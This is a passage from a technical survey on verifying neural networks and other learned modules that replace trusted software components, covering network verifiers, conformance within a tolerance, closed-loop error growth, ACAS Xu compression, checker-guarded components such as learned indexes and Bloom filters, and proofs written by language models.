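VerSAILLE's theorem connects results from two separate tools, so a person has to check that both tools used the same network and the same condition. Vehicle makes this connection in software by linking network verifiers to Agda, a programming language and proof checker, so that a proof about a program can use a fact that a verifier has established about the network. According to Teuber and colleagues, Vehicle can import only linear properties in the standard layout. The toy car's condition should qualify, but the cruise-control condition would not, because it includes the square of the speed.

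However the proofs are joined, the guarantee depends on the verifier being right when it reports that there is no counterexample. Anyone can check a reported counterexample by running the network on it, but a false report that none exists gives them nothing comparable to check, so the guarantee loses its basis without any warning. Because of this concern, the competition awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark made entirely of queries with hidden counterexamples, so a tool that declares any of them safe probably has a bug.

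Some tools in the competition also offer weaker results under similar names. SobolBox searches by sampling, and its developer describes its "no counterexample" verdict as high-confidence but unsound. NNV includes a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Neither result is enough to apply VerSAILLE's theorem. An engineer should also check whether the verifier accounts for rounding in the deployed code, because a proof about real numbers does not automatically cover it.

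### How large a network can be

The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues had verified in 2024 were the collision-avoidance networks, with 270 ReLU units. They considered this size to be at the frontier for global properties, which have to hold over a network's full input range. Other recent work on global properties had reached about 100 units, and comparable unlimited-time results for network controllers had not exceeded 30. Verifiers can sometimes handle hundreds of thousands of units when they only have to show that small changes to one input don't change the answer. But that covers a tiny part of the input space, and an envelope has to hold everywhere inside the invariant.

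The 2025 competition shows the same pattern. The table lists some of its problems, and the tools may not have solved all of them.

| Problem | Parameters | Inputs that vary | What the tool has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a controller for a model quadrotor | 275 | 6 | The controlled system is stable within a given region |
| Certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | A network that serves as a safety argument is valid |
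| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The advice is correct in stated situations |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Tiny changes to a picture don't change its label |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | Up to about 150,000 | Changes to some or all pixels of a picture don't change its label |

The verification problems most similar to replacing a component involve control over a range of states, and they use the smallest networks. A reported network size such as 138 million parameters is therefore little evidence of whether a tool can verify a controller with a few thousand.

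Within that range, the tools have improved much. When researchers first checked the ten ACAS Xu properties, the runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2025 VNN-COMP competition allowed 116 seconds for each. α,β-CROWN's developers report that a new technique for discarding parts of the search cut the running time by more than half on problems about controller stability. The tools are also becoming available in ordinary engineering software. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows how to run the verifier from MATLAB, starting with R2026a. VNN-COMP scheduled its next round for July 2026, so the ranking of tools may have changed.

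Memory is one of the obstacles to verifying larger networks. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) addresses it by applying the assume-guarantee rule inside a single network. Its framework, CoVeNN, splits the verification into a sequence of smaller problems. In the simplest case, C is a condition on the values in the middle of the network, which the early layers must ensure and the later layers may assume. If C is too loose, the proof about the later layers fails even though the network meets its specification, so CoVeNN refines its conditions step by step. On 7 networks and 140 properties, it verified nearly seven times as many problems as the leading verifiers. This suggests that the 2024 limits were partly limits of the method, though it doesn't mean that CoVeNN can handle networks seven times as large.

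Reducing the number of inputs that vary can also make a large network manageable. In one of the competition's benchmarks, an aircraft steers along a taxiway using camera images, much like the TaxiNet system. A second network, placed in front of the controller, generates the image from the plane's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network therefore has only four inputs, and a verifier can cover all their values. The result holds for images that the generator can produce, and whether those include real camera images is an open question for each system.

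### What this means for language models

None of these methods comes close to proving that a large language model stays inside an envelope for every possible prompt. The networks in the 2025 competition that most resemble a language model in architecture are two small vision transformers. Their designers limited them to two or three layers with three attention heads each, and replaced one standard operation with a simpler one to make verification easier. These networks classify about 60 percent of pictures correctly. A language model with seven billion parameters is roughly 90,000 times as large.

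Language models are hard to verify partly because of their size and partly because the requirement on their answers is often something like "the summary is accurate", which nobody knows how to write as a formula over the text. The toy car's specification, by contrast, is an inequality between two numbers. When the requirement on a language model is precise, for instance that the answer must be a number within given limits, a few lines of ordinary code can check each answer, so there is little reason to verify the model.

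Researchers have verified small networks that work alongside a language model. Kaulen and colleagues describe the competition's safeNLP benchmark, in which a language model turns a sentence into a list of 30 numbers. A classifier with one hidden layer of 128 units then decides, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The designers collected many rewordings of each question and drew the smallest box that contained the resulting lists of numbers. The task is to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. A successful proof covers the classifier but not the language model in front of it, and a new rewording may land outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

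## Networks that only approximate the old component

Sometimes there is no envelope to check a network against, because the old proof covers only one controller, or because the old component is itself the specification, as with the ACAS Xu tables. Engineers then often try to prove that the network stays close to the old component. How much of the guarantee this preserves depends on how small errors affect the rest of the system.

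### Conformance within ε

Even two implementations of the same network rarely agree exactly. In *Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components*, Attala (2023) ran one small network in Java, C++ and Python on 30,000 inputs and found differences of up to a millionth. A useful comparison therefore has to tolerate some error.

Attala and colleagues build the tolerance into refinement. A component Q conforms to P within ε, written Q conf(ε) P, when Q refines a relaxed version of P whose output values may differ from P's by at most ε. Only the output values are relaxed, so Q must still accept the inputs that P accepts and send its outputs when P would. A module that never sends an output therefore doesn't conform for any ε. For the toy car's controller v = −5p, conformance within 0.5 m/s means the network's velocity lies between −5p − 0.5 and −5p + 0.5 at every position.

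Conformance can be combined with ordinary refinement without increasing ε. If Q refines P, and R conforms to Q within ε, then R also conforms to P within ε. This is because P allows every output of Q, so an output within ε of one of Q's is within ε of one that P allows. An engineer can therefore start from a specification that leaves choices open, refine it by hand to a definite controller, and train a network to imitate that controller.

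If R is within ε of Q, and Q is within ε of P, then R may be as far as 2ε from P. Attala points out that conformance within ε is not transitive and, in general, not compositional. This makes it unsuitable for comparing one network with another, which matters after retraining. The replacement theorem doesn't apply to it either, so a system may fail to conform within ε even when the new component does.

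### A network in a Segway's controller

Attala and colleagues tried their method on the control software of a Segway robot, which they modelled in RoboChart, a diagram language for robot software. The old component computes

output = P·e + D·d,

where e is the error in the robot's angle, d measures how that error is changing, and P and D are constants. Engineers call this a proportional-derivative controller. The network that replaces it has a single hidden layer. Nobody needs a network to save two multiplications, so the case only demonstrates the method.

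The method works only for cyclic, memoryless controllers, which read all their inputs, send all their outputs, and then start again without storing anything. The Segway's controller qualifies because it receives d as an input. A controller that kept its own running total of past errors would not qualify, though an engineer could move the total outside the controller and pass it in. Attala and colleagues also had to restructure their original model, using refinement to separate the angle controller from a larger one.

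The proof of conformance then goes as follows:

1. Split the claim into two conditions, one for the moments when the network is waiting to receive or send a value, and one for the completed cycle.
2. Show that both conditions follow if no input makes the network's output differ from the formula's by ε or more.
3. Divide the range of each input into c + 1 intervals. With two inputs this gives (c + 1)² cells.
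4. For each cell, ask the network verifier Marabou whether the output can be too low or too high.
5. If Marabou finds such an input, retrain the network with it and try again.

The method uses cells because Marabou cannot directly handle a claim about every real number in a range. But the queries compare the network's output with the formula's value at the corners of a cell rather than at the input itself. A network that passes can therefore differ from the formula by up to ε plus the amount the formula varies across the cell. On the toy car, −5p varies by 0.05 m/s across a cell 1 cm wide, so an engineer who needs conformance within 0.5 m/s should set ε to 0.45 m/s in the queries.

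The number of cells also grows quickly with the number of inputs. At 200 intervals per input, two inputs give 40,000 cells and five give 320 billion. For a linear formula such as the Segway's, it should be possible to avoid the cells by extending the network to output the difference between its original output and the formula. The toy car's network is extended in a similar way to output p + 0.1v.

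The system property in this case study is that both motor speeds equal P times the angle whenever P is nonzero, the other constants are zero and the angle is within its permitted range. Attala and colleagues proved this for the original software. Because the version with the network conforms to the original, the property also holds for that version, up to a tolerance. A later talk, *Verifying System-Level Properties of Neural-Network Robotic Controllers* (Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock, 2024), describes the result as substitutability with a guaranteed error bound.

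That description is fair for a property that covers only one pass from the sensor to the motors. But the property does not imply that the Segway stays upright, because each motor command changes the next angle the controller reads, and errors can build up from one cycle to the next.

### How errors grow in a closed loop

This can break a guarantee, as in the toy car example. Suppose a network conforms to v = −5p within 0.5 m/s, and the car starts 1.6 m from the wall. In the worst case, the network always drives the car towards the wall 0.5 m/s faster than the old controller would from the same position.

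| Time (s) | Old controller: distance to wall (m) | Network: distance to wall (m) | Gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.325 | 0.075 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1125 | 0.0875 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.00625 | 0.094 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.047 | 0.097 |

The two cars are never more than 10 cm apart, and the network's car still hits the wall in the fifth period.

To see where the 10 cm comes from, let eₖ be the gap after k periods and dₖ the network's error in period k, which is at most 0.5 m/s in size. The old controller halves the distance to the wall in each period. The network does the same and then adds 0.1·dₖ. Subtracting one path from the other gives

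eₖ₊₁ = 0.5·eₖ + 0.1·dₖ, so |eₖ₊₁| ≤ 0.5·|eₖ| + 0.05.

If both cars start at the same place, the gap after k periods is at most 0.1·(1 − 0.5ᵏ) m, which is always below 0.1 m. Each period halves the previous gap and adds at most 0.05 m, so the gap can't grow past 0.1 m.

For other systems, the recurrence has the form

|eₖ₊₁| ≤ L·|eₖ| + Tε,

where L is the factor by which the old closed loop stretches or shrinks a gap between two states in one period. The long-term result depends on L:

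- If L is less than 1, the gap never exceeds Tε/(1 − L).
- If L is 1, the gap can grow by Tε in every period. An old controller that drives at a constant speed is an example. With an error of 0.5 m/s, the cars can be 30 m apart after a minute.
- If L is greater than 1, the gap can grow exponentially.

The controller v = p, which always drives away from the wall, has L = 1.1. With a constant error of −0.5 m/s and a start at 1 m, the network's car is 9.2 m from the wall after 3 seconds, while the old controller's car is 17.4 m away. Both cars are safe despite the gap of over 8 m. From 0.4 m, however, the network's car moves toward the wall and hits it within 1.7 seconds. A bound on the gap therefore doesn't by itself show whether the network's car is safe, because a small gap can be more dangerous than a large one.

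The same recurrence shows why conformance is not compositional. Suppose the network's car has drifted almost 10 cm closer to the wall than the old controller's car, and the network's error now changes sign. The old controller's formula gives velocities that differ by nearly 0.5 m/s for the two positions, and the network's error adds another 0.5 m/s in the same direction. The two systems' commands then differ by nearly 1 m/s, although the network never differs from the formula by more than 0.5 m/s at the same position.

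### Aiming for a margin

The engineer can restore the guarantee by training the network to imitate a more cautious controller that heads for a point 0.1 m from the wall:

v = −5·(p − 0.1) = −5p + 0.5.

A network within 0.5 m/s of this controller returns at least −5p + 0.5 − 0.5 = −5p, so the car approaches the wall no faster than it did under the original controller. This means p + 0.1v is at least 0.5p, so the network satisfies the envelope for every p > 0.

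In general, a controller v = −K·(p − m) needs a margin m of at least ε/K, provided that KT is less than 1. A network that is ten times as accurate, with ε = 0.05 m/s, needs a margin of 1 cm. However, adding a margin means the car no longer stops where it used to. With the 10 cm margin, errors in the other direction can make it settle as far as 20 cm from the wall, which is a problem if it has to reach a charging point there.

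This calculation suggests a general way to use conformance, which is to prove the system safe with a relaxed version of P, a control envelope that allows any output within ε of P's. A network that conforms to P within ε refines this relaxed version by definition, so the replacement theorem then transfers the guarantee to the network. The safety proof with the relaxed version succeeds for v = −5p + 0.5 but fails for v = −5p. Alsmeier and colleagues use the same approach on a larger scale in their error-tolerant predictive controller.

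An envelope of constant width is often stricter than necessary. The toy car is in danger only if the network drives it too fast towards the wall, but conformance also limits errors in the other direction. An engineer who already has the real envelope should check the network against it, as VerSAILLE does.

### Comparing whole paths

Control theorists have a related notion that applies to paths from the start. In the approximate bisimulation of Girard and Pappas, two systems are related with precision δ if there is a relation between their states under which the observations of related states differ by at most δ. Whenever either system takes a step from a pair of related states, the other must also have a matching step that leads to related states again.

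For the toy car, the relation is "the two positions are at most 0.1 m apart". If this is true before a period, the gap afterwards is at most 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.1 m, so the relation also holds in every later period. For a safety property, it is enough that the old system can match every step of the new one.

A safety guarantee then transfers with a loss of δ. If the old system keeps p > 0.1, the new one keeps p > 0. The controller v = −5p doesn't keep p > 0.1, because it gets arbitrarily close to the wall. The cautious controller does if the car starts more than 0.1 m away, because it halves the distance to the 0.1 m point in each period and never passes it. The earlier envelope calculation is a little better, since it also covers cars that start closer than 0.1 m.

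Attala and colleagues note that their definition concerns a network's outputs, while similar work by Dupont and colleagues on approximate refinement for continuous systems concerns a system's trajectories. Proofs about outputs are easier because they don't involve the physics, but a guarantee such as "the car never hits the wall" requires a proof about trajectories.

Carbin and colleagues studied the same question for ordinary programs in 2012. In their relaxed programs, a statement may give some variables any values that satisfy a stated condition. This can save time, for example, by allowing a less accurate result. The programmer proves a relation between each run of the original program and the runs of the relaxed one, and uses it to show that properties of the original also hold for the relaxed program.

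If the relaxation cannot influence the variables in an assertion, the relation is equality and the old proof still works. For instance, if a relaxed program computes less accurate prices but uses the same array positions, the proof that it never reads outside the array is unaffected. The toy car's assertion p > 0 is harder because the relaxed velocity changes p. If p > 0 in the original run and the two runs' values of p differ by less than 0.1 m, it follows only that p > −0.1 in the relaxed run.

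For a learned module, this suggests sorting the system's guarantees by whether they can depend on the module's exact output before doing any numerical work. Those that cannot need only the checks for crashes and invalid values.

### When the output is a choice

A small approximation error can change what a system does when the system uses the approximated numbers to make a choice. The ACAS Xu networks approximate the table's scores, and the aircraft follows the advisory with the best score. If every network score is within ε of the table's, the network can pick a different advisory only if the table's scores for the two advisories differ by at most 2ε.

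If each of the network's scores is within ε of the table's, the network picks the same advisory as the table whenever the table's best advisory leads by more than 2ε. Where two advisories are nearly tied, a tiny error can turn "weak left" into "weak right". That may be harmless, since the table scores both turns about equally. But similar scores are not a reason to switch between them every second unless the scores include the cost of switching. Near-ties may explain why Boniol and colleagues found such low agreement on turns, although they did not report how close the scores were.

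A network can also fail by returning an invalid command that lies between valid ones. *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2023) gives an example in which the valid commands in some state are −3, −2, 2 and 3. A network trained to minimise its average error might return 0. For a robot that could pass an obstacle on either side, this would mean driving straight at it. Majumdar and colleagues avoid this problem by having the network score each possible command, then choosing the highest-scoring one.

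### How the ACAS Xu tables shrank

The original calculation behind ACAS Xu produces hundreds of gigabytes of scores. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) explains that the designers reduced the horizontal table by a factor of about 180, to over 2 GB, by keeping fewer points. The paper estimates that the system would need at least 4 GB of memory, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB. The networks of Julian and colleagues solved the storage problem but gave no guarantee that their advice matched the table's.

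For several years, researchers mostly verified properties of these networks in isolation, such as whether a network advises a turn when an intruder is directly ahead. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop, in which the aircraft move and the networks give new advice every second. They rounded the states to a grid and worked backwards from collisions. Where this failed to prove safety, they made the grid finer until they found encounters in which the real networks also led to a collision.

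In one trace, an intruder approaches from almost directly behind. From second 60 to second 68, the networks advise a weak right turn while the distance falls from about 4,200 to 2,500 feet. They switch to a strong right turn at second 69. By second 71, the intruder is less than 1,800 feet away, with five seconds left before the aircraft lose vertical separation.

These results show that the compressed system isn't safe in every encounter, but not that the compression caused the collisions. Establishing that would require running the same encounters with the table, which itself violates some of the safety properties specified for the networks.

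### Storing the exceptions

If the old component has a finite number of possible inputs, a simple method can correct an inexact network so that the system matches the component exactly. The engineer runs the network on every input and stores the correct answer in a small table wherever the network is wrong. When the system runs, it checks this table before using the network. Christensen and colleagues call the combination a Safety Net.

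Damour and colleagues proposed such a hybrid for ACAS Xu in 2021. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, the method divides the input space into boxes and uses a network verifier to check whether the network's advice agrees with the table throughout each box. A fast approximate tool handles most boxes, and two slower solvers check those it leaves undecided. Any box without a proof goes into the stored table. At run time, a small program checks whether the current input lies in a stored box and uses the network only if it doesn't.

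The study covered a reduced problem with both speeds fixed and no time left before the loss of vertical separation, which gave 304,000 boxes. The two best networks agreed with the table on 95.4 and 95.8 percent of the boxes, and the stored parts took up 162 and 39 kB. Christensen and colleagues give the first network's size as 122 MB. That may be a unit error, since a layer of 50 nodes like the ones it uses needs only about 10 kB.

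Their own study covers HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical collision avoidance. They compared many network designs and found that three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 nodes gave the smallest total size. These networks matched at least 97 percent of the data, and a stored table corrected the rest. Together, the network and correction table were almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table for HCAS and more than 10 times smaller for VCAS, where the correction table takes up most of the space.

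The full versions of ACAS X have up to 10,000 times as many states as these simplified systems. If the networks' error rate stayed at 3 percent, the stored table would grow by the same factor and might no longer fit. The widely used ACAS Xu networks would be a poor starting point because they disagree with the tables on many of the turn states.

Part of the problem may be how those networks are divided, with a separate one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. When Boniol and colleagues used software to reorder the variables in their exact decision diagrams to save space, it consistently put time last, which suggests that time has little influence on the advice. They conclude that splitting the networks by time may not be the best choice. Their diagrams are also a baseline for the hybrids to beat, because they are small and exact without any network.

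The two Safety Net studies prove agreement in different senses. Damour and colleagues checked whole boxes, so their result covers every input inside a box, while Christensen and colleagues checked only the table's grid points. An aircraft is almost never exactly on a grid point, and the grid-point proof doesn't constrain the network's output anywhere else. The certified tables round each state to the nearest grid point before the lookup. Agreement on the grid points is enough if the hybrid rounds the same way before calling the network, but the proof doesn't cover a network that receives the unrounded state.

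Majumdar and colleagues start from a controller that already comes with a proof. It is computed on a finite model and lists, for each state, all the commands that let the system reach its target and avoid obstacles. They train a network to pick one of these commands, test it in every state, and store the valid commands wherever its choice isn't on the list. The resulting controller succeeds from exactly the same states as the original.

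A network that only has to choose a valid command, not a particular one, requires fewer corrections than a Safety Net. In six test systems, the networks chose an invalid command in 0.002 to 3.6 percent of states. The largest controller, for a car with five state variables, took up 47 GB, and its network takes up 1.5 MB. The network fails in 0.45 percent of states, and the corrections for those states need about 210 MB if they take up a proportional share of the original table. The network and corrections together are then about 220 times smaller than the original controller, while the network alone is over 30,000 times smaller. Storing one valid command for each of these states, instead of all the valid commands, would reduce the size further.

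Majumdar and colleagues also compared stored exceptions with a uniform error margin on a related task, in which networks predicted which states the system could reach next. For the margin, they found the largest error anywhere and enlarged every prediction by that amount, so a single bad prediction could make the margin large everywhere. The networks took up 488 kB for each system, but the enlarged predictions increased the number of possible transitions in the model by 59 percent on average. With stored exceptions, which handle each bad prediction separately, the increase was only 3 percent, but the networks took up 13 to 33 MB.

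The guarantee is still no more reliable than the finite model. In these experiments, Majumdar and colleagues built the models from sampled runs, so each model is correct only with a stated level of confidence. Storing exceptions also requires a list of all possible inputs, which is feasible for a table with 90 million entries but not for a module that reads camera images or text.

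## Checking each answer before the system uses it

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but one multiplication confirms that 89 and 97 work. When a component produces answers like these, an engineer can replace it with a learned module without proving anything about that module. The system uses the module's answer only if a small verified checker accepts it.

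Amiri, Kraska and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Firewalls for Synthesized Database Components*, use this design to put code written by AI agents inside databases. Let f be the untrusted component and g a trusted one. The system returns f(x) if check(x, f(x)) succeeds and g(x) if it fails. The proof that every returned answer is correct has two cases:

- If the check succeeds, f(x) is correct because the checker is sound, meaning that it accepts only correct answers.
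- If the check fails, the system returns g(x), which is correct by g's own proof.

Neither case uses any fact about what f computes, so f can be a neural network, a language model or a program that nobody understands.

A sound checker ensures that the system never uses a wrong answer, but it doesn't ensure that the system gets an answer. If the system requests a new proposal after every rejection, it may loop forever. If it stops after a fixed number of attempts and has no slow path g, it ends with an exception. Total correctness therefore also requires a limit on attempts and a correct g. Amiri and colleagues also assume that f always halts, doesn't crash and doesn't change anything outside its own scope. Enforcing these assumptions requires a timer and isolated memory.

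The replacement can be too slow even when every answer is right. Suppose proposing and checking an answer take 100 ns together, and the verified component g takes 900 ns. If the checker rejects a share q of the proposals, the average time is 100 + 900q ns, which is faster than g alone when q is below 8/9. But after each rejection the system must also run g, so that answer takes 1,000 ns. If the system's proof assumes an answer within 900 ns, the proof no longer holds.

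### Learned indexes

Kraska, Beutel and colleagues (2017) describe the original learned database index in *The Case for Learned Index Structures*. They train a model to predict a key's position in sorted data, then run it on every stored key and record the largest error in each direction. A lookup searches only the range those errors allow around the predicted position. Because the errors were measured on every stored key, the search always finds a key that is in the data. This design therefore needs no proof about the model's predictions, unlike the verified index of Wei and colleagues described earlier.

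Lookups for keys that don't exist are harder to check. Suppose the keys 10, 20, 30, ..., 100 are at positions 0 to 9, and the model's prediction for each is off by at most one position. A user asks for all records with keys of 35 or more, so the correct starting position is 3, where key 40 is. Nobody tested the model on 35, and it predicts position 7. The lookup searches positions 6 to 8, finds only keys larger than 35, and returns position 6. The query then silently omits the records with keys 40, 50 and 60.

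This can't happen if the model is monotone, meaning its prediction never falls as the key rises. The prediction for 35 must then lie between those for 30 and 40, and so between 1 and 4, inclusive. Searching one position to either side then gives the right result, provided the search returns the next position when every key it has checked is too small. For this reason, *Why Are Learned Indexes So Effective but Sometimes Ineffective?* (2024) lists monotonicity among the requirements for a learned index.

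For models that aren't monotone, Kraska and colleagues suggest widening the search whenever the result is at the edge of the searched area. Another option is exponential search, which checks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on positions away from the prediction until it has passed the key, and then searches in between. Because the data are sorted, this corrects any prediction error, so the system no longer needs stored error bounds.

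Amiri and colleagues check the proposed position directly. For a sorted array A of length |A| and a key K, they accept position p only if

0 ≤ p ≤ |A|, and (p = 0 or A[p−1] < K), and (p = |A| or A[p] ≥ K).

The check passes if the key just before p is less than K and the key at p is at least K. Since the array is sorted, every earlier key is also less than K and every later key is also at least K, so p is correct whether or not K is in the array. In the example, a proposal of 6 fails because the key at position 5 is 60, which is not below 35. Binary search over the whole array then finds position 3.

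The check takes a few extra instructions and sometimes an extra memory access. It is sound only if the array is sorted and nothing changes it between the check and the use, so the trusted base must include the code that ensures both conditions.

In the experiments, a coding agent wrote a separate index for each dataset, and some were up to three times as fast as learned indexes designed by people. The check never rejected a position, which is good for speed but means that the experiments never ran the fallback. A team that uses this design should test it with deliberately wrong positions before relying on it.

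The speed of a learned index depends on how well a model fits the data. On about 200 million map records, Kraska and colleagues' fastest learned index took 82 ns per lookup, against 265 ns for the best B-tree, the usual index structure, and needed about an eighth of the memory. On text keys, their best learned index was only about 10 percent faster than a comparable B-tree, and several others were slower. To limit the slowdown on data that is hard to fit, they can replace any part of the model whose stored error is too large with a B-tree. In the worst case, the whole index becomes a B-tree and runs at a B-tree's speed. In *Benchmarking Learned Indexes*, Marcus, Kipf and colleagues (2020) also found learned indexes faster than conventional ones on four real, read-only datasets held in memory.

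### One check in advance, or none

If a component will only receive a few known inputs, the engineer can check all the answers before deployment. Amiri and colleagues apply this to data compression. An agent writes a compression program for one particular file, and the system accepts it only if decompression reproduces that file exactly. The program may fail on every other file, but the system never uses it for them. One such program produced compressed text about 1.5 times smaller than the output of Zstandard, a common general-purpose compressor. The test is conclusive only if the program is deterministic, because otherwise it could fail the next time it runs.

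Some components need no check because their outputs affect only speed. A database often has several ways to run a query, all with the same result, and it chooses among them by estimating how many records each step will produce. A bad estimate leads to a slow query but never to a wrong result. With an estimator written by an agent, PostgreSQL chose query plans that beat its usual ones by 33 percent on one benchmark and 68 percent on another. A guarantee on response time would still need its own argument.

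### The learned Bloom filter

A Bloom filter records which keys are in a set. A database can use one to avoid slow disk reads for keys it doesn't have. The filter is an array of bits that all start at 0. Several hash functions map each key to positions in the array, and storing a key sets the bits at those positions to 1. A query returns "yes" if all the bits for its key are 1, so stored keys always get a "yes". A key outside the set also gets a "yes" if stored keys have set all its bits, which is called a false positive.

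Kraska and colleagues save memory by putting a classifier in front of the filter. The classifier gives each key a score, and the structure returns "yes" if the score reaches a threshold τ. During construction, every stored key that scores below τ goes into a smaller backup Bloom filter. A query that scores below τ gets the backup filter's answer.

However bad the classifier is, no stored key is missed as long as the classifier gives each key the same score during construction and during a query. A stored key either scores at least τ and gets a "yes", or it is in the backup filter, which also returns "yes". But suppose τ is 0.5 and a key scores 0.5000001 on the machine that builds the filter and 0.4999999 on the one that uses it. The key isn't in the backup filter, so the query misses it. In Attala's tests, differences of about this size occurred between versions of the same network. Retraining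 the classifier without rebuilding the backup filter would cause the same problem on a larger scale.

The false-positive rate has no such protection. Let c be the share of queries for absent keys that the classifier wrongly accepts, and b the backup filter's false-positive rate. The total rate is

c + (1 − c)·b.

If both rates are 0.5 percent, the total false positive rate is about 1 percent. If the queries change and c rises to 10 percent, the total rises to about 10.5 percent. An ordinary Bloom filter doesn't have this problem, because its false positive rate is the same for any set of distinct queries chosen independently of the hash functions.

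Mitzenmacher (2019), in *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters, and Optimizing by Sandwiching*, gives an example in which the keys are numbers below a million, 500 of them between 1,000 and 2,000 and 500 from the whole range. The classifier accepts every number between 1,000 and 2,000. Mitzenmacher puts the false-positive rate at 0.0004 if queries come evenly from the whole range, and at 0.0022 if they come only from numbers below 100,000. These figures look somewhat low, since about 500 numbers in the accepted range are not keys, which would give rates of about 0.0007 and 0.0052. Either way, the rate increases several times although the filter hasn't changed.

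Such a shift is likely in security applications, where queries often resemble the stored keys. Kraska and colleagues tested a filter for 1.7 million phishing addresses. For a false-positive rate of 1 percent, an ordinary filter needed 2.04 MB and the learned one needed 1.31 MB, a saving of 36 percent, even though the classifier missed 55 percent of the stored addresses and the backup filter had to store them. The saving was 60 percent when the addresses outside the stored set were random, and 21 percent when they were legitimate ones that could be mistaken for phishing pages.

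To save memory, Mitzenmacher proposes placing another ordinary Bloom filter, containing all the keys, in front of the classifier. This filter also limits the damage from a bad classifier. If the filter's false-positive rate is a, the total rate is a·(c + (1 − c)·b), which is never more than a. For example, if a is 5 percent, the total is 5 percent even when the classifier accepts everything. An engineer whose system relies on a fixed limit could therefore choose a to meet it.

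### Solvers and compilers that justify their answers

Sometimes an answer is hard to check unless a justification comes with it. A SAT solver looks for values that make a logical formula true. As with a network verifier, a reported solution is easy to check but a report that none exists is not, so many solvers print a proof with such a report. For example, the following four conditions can't all be true:

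- a or b
- a or not b
- not a or b
- not a or not b

Suppose a solver reports that no values of a and b satisfy all four of the clauses "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b". The first two require a to be true, since otherwise b would have to be both true and false. The last two likewise require a to be false, which is a contradiction. A real proof may have millions of such steps, but the checker only has to confirm that each one follows from earlier lines. An accepted proof is therefore sound whether the solver chose its search path with a learned heuristic or at random. Soundness doesn't guarantee termination, so the search may still run out of time without an answer. If a network verifier printed such proofs, others could check its reports that no counterexample exists.

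Compilers offer a similar choice. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) describes a compiler transformation as correct if the compiled program's observable behaviours are a subset of the source program's. This is refinement, with the source program as the old component. A verified compiler has a proof that this holds for every program it compiles. Translation validation instead checks each compiled program against its source, so it can be used with an unverified optimiser, including a learned one.

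Suppose an optimiser replaces x/2, for an integer x, with a faster shift of the bits of x one place to the right. For x = 7, both give 3. For x = −1, division in C rounds toward zero and gives 0, while the usual shift gives −1. The validator would reject the change and report x = −1 as a counterexample. If it can prove that x is never negative at that point in the program, it can accept the change. When the validator rejects a change or runs out of time, the compiler keeps the unoptimised code, which is slower but already correct.

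### Predictions about the future

Some proposals can't be checked when the system needs them because their quality depends on what happens later. Algorithms with predictions limit the harm by restricting how far a prediction can change what the system does. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and defines two main measures. Both use the ratio of the algorithm's objective value, which it tries to minimize, to the lowest value possible with full knowledge of the future. Consistency is the worst ratio when the prediction is exact, and robustness is the worst ratio over all predictions, however wrong.

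Their running example is ski rental. Renting costs 1 per day, buying costs B, and the skier doesn't know how many days they will ski. The best fixed rule without predictions is to rent for B − 1 days and then buy, which never costs more than twice the optimum. A skier who simply trusts a prediction of a short season never buys, so if the season turns out to be long, the total rent can reach any multiple of the optimum.

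A rule by Purohit and colleagues uses the prediction more carefully. It has a parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust. If the predicted number of days is at least B, the skier buys at the start of day λB. Otherwise the skier rents and buys only at the start of day B/λ. With B = 100 and λ = 0.5, those are days 50 and 200:

| Predicted season | Actual days | Cost under the rule | Lowest possible cost | Ratio |
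|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days or more | 150 | 49 + 100 = 149 | 100 | 1.49 |
| 100 days or more | 50 | 49 + 100 = 149 | 50 | 2.98 |
| Under 100 days | 60 | 60 | 60 | 1 |
| Under 100 days | 300 | 199 + 100 = 299 | 100 | 2.99 |

With λ = 0.5, the ratio is at most 1 + λ = 1.5 when the prediction is right and at most 1 + 1/λ = 3 when it is wrong. With λ = 0.1, these limits become 1.1 and 11.

The worst-case bound still holds when the advice is bad, but it may be weaker than before. If a system's proof relied on the old rule's factor of 2, a rule with a factor of 3 doesn't meet the contract, however well it does on average. Zhao and colleagues also distinguish robustness from smoothness, where the bound grows with the size of the prediction error. If that growth has no limit, the bound gives no worst-case guarantee. They add that these results usually leave out the resources needed to run the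 predictor and the effects on other components, so the engineer has to include both in the system's proof.

### Code and proofs written by language models

A language model can also write the replacement component as ordinary code, or write the proof that a component meets its contract. A proof checker then serves as the verified checker. This happens before deployment, so a failed attempt wastes time and money but doesn't affect the running system.

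CryptoProver is the largest example here. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) used it to verify Curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that the messaging app Signal uses, without changing the library's code. People supplied the contracts of the library's public functions and a set of trusted facts, and a language model wrote everything in between, including the contracts of internal helper steps. Verus, a verification tool for Rust programs, checked the result.

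Proof checking limits the risk of letting a model write internal contracts. If an internal contract is false, its proof fails. If it is true but too weak, the proof of some public function that depends on it fails. The fixed public contracts are therefore proved only if every proof they depend on succeeds.

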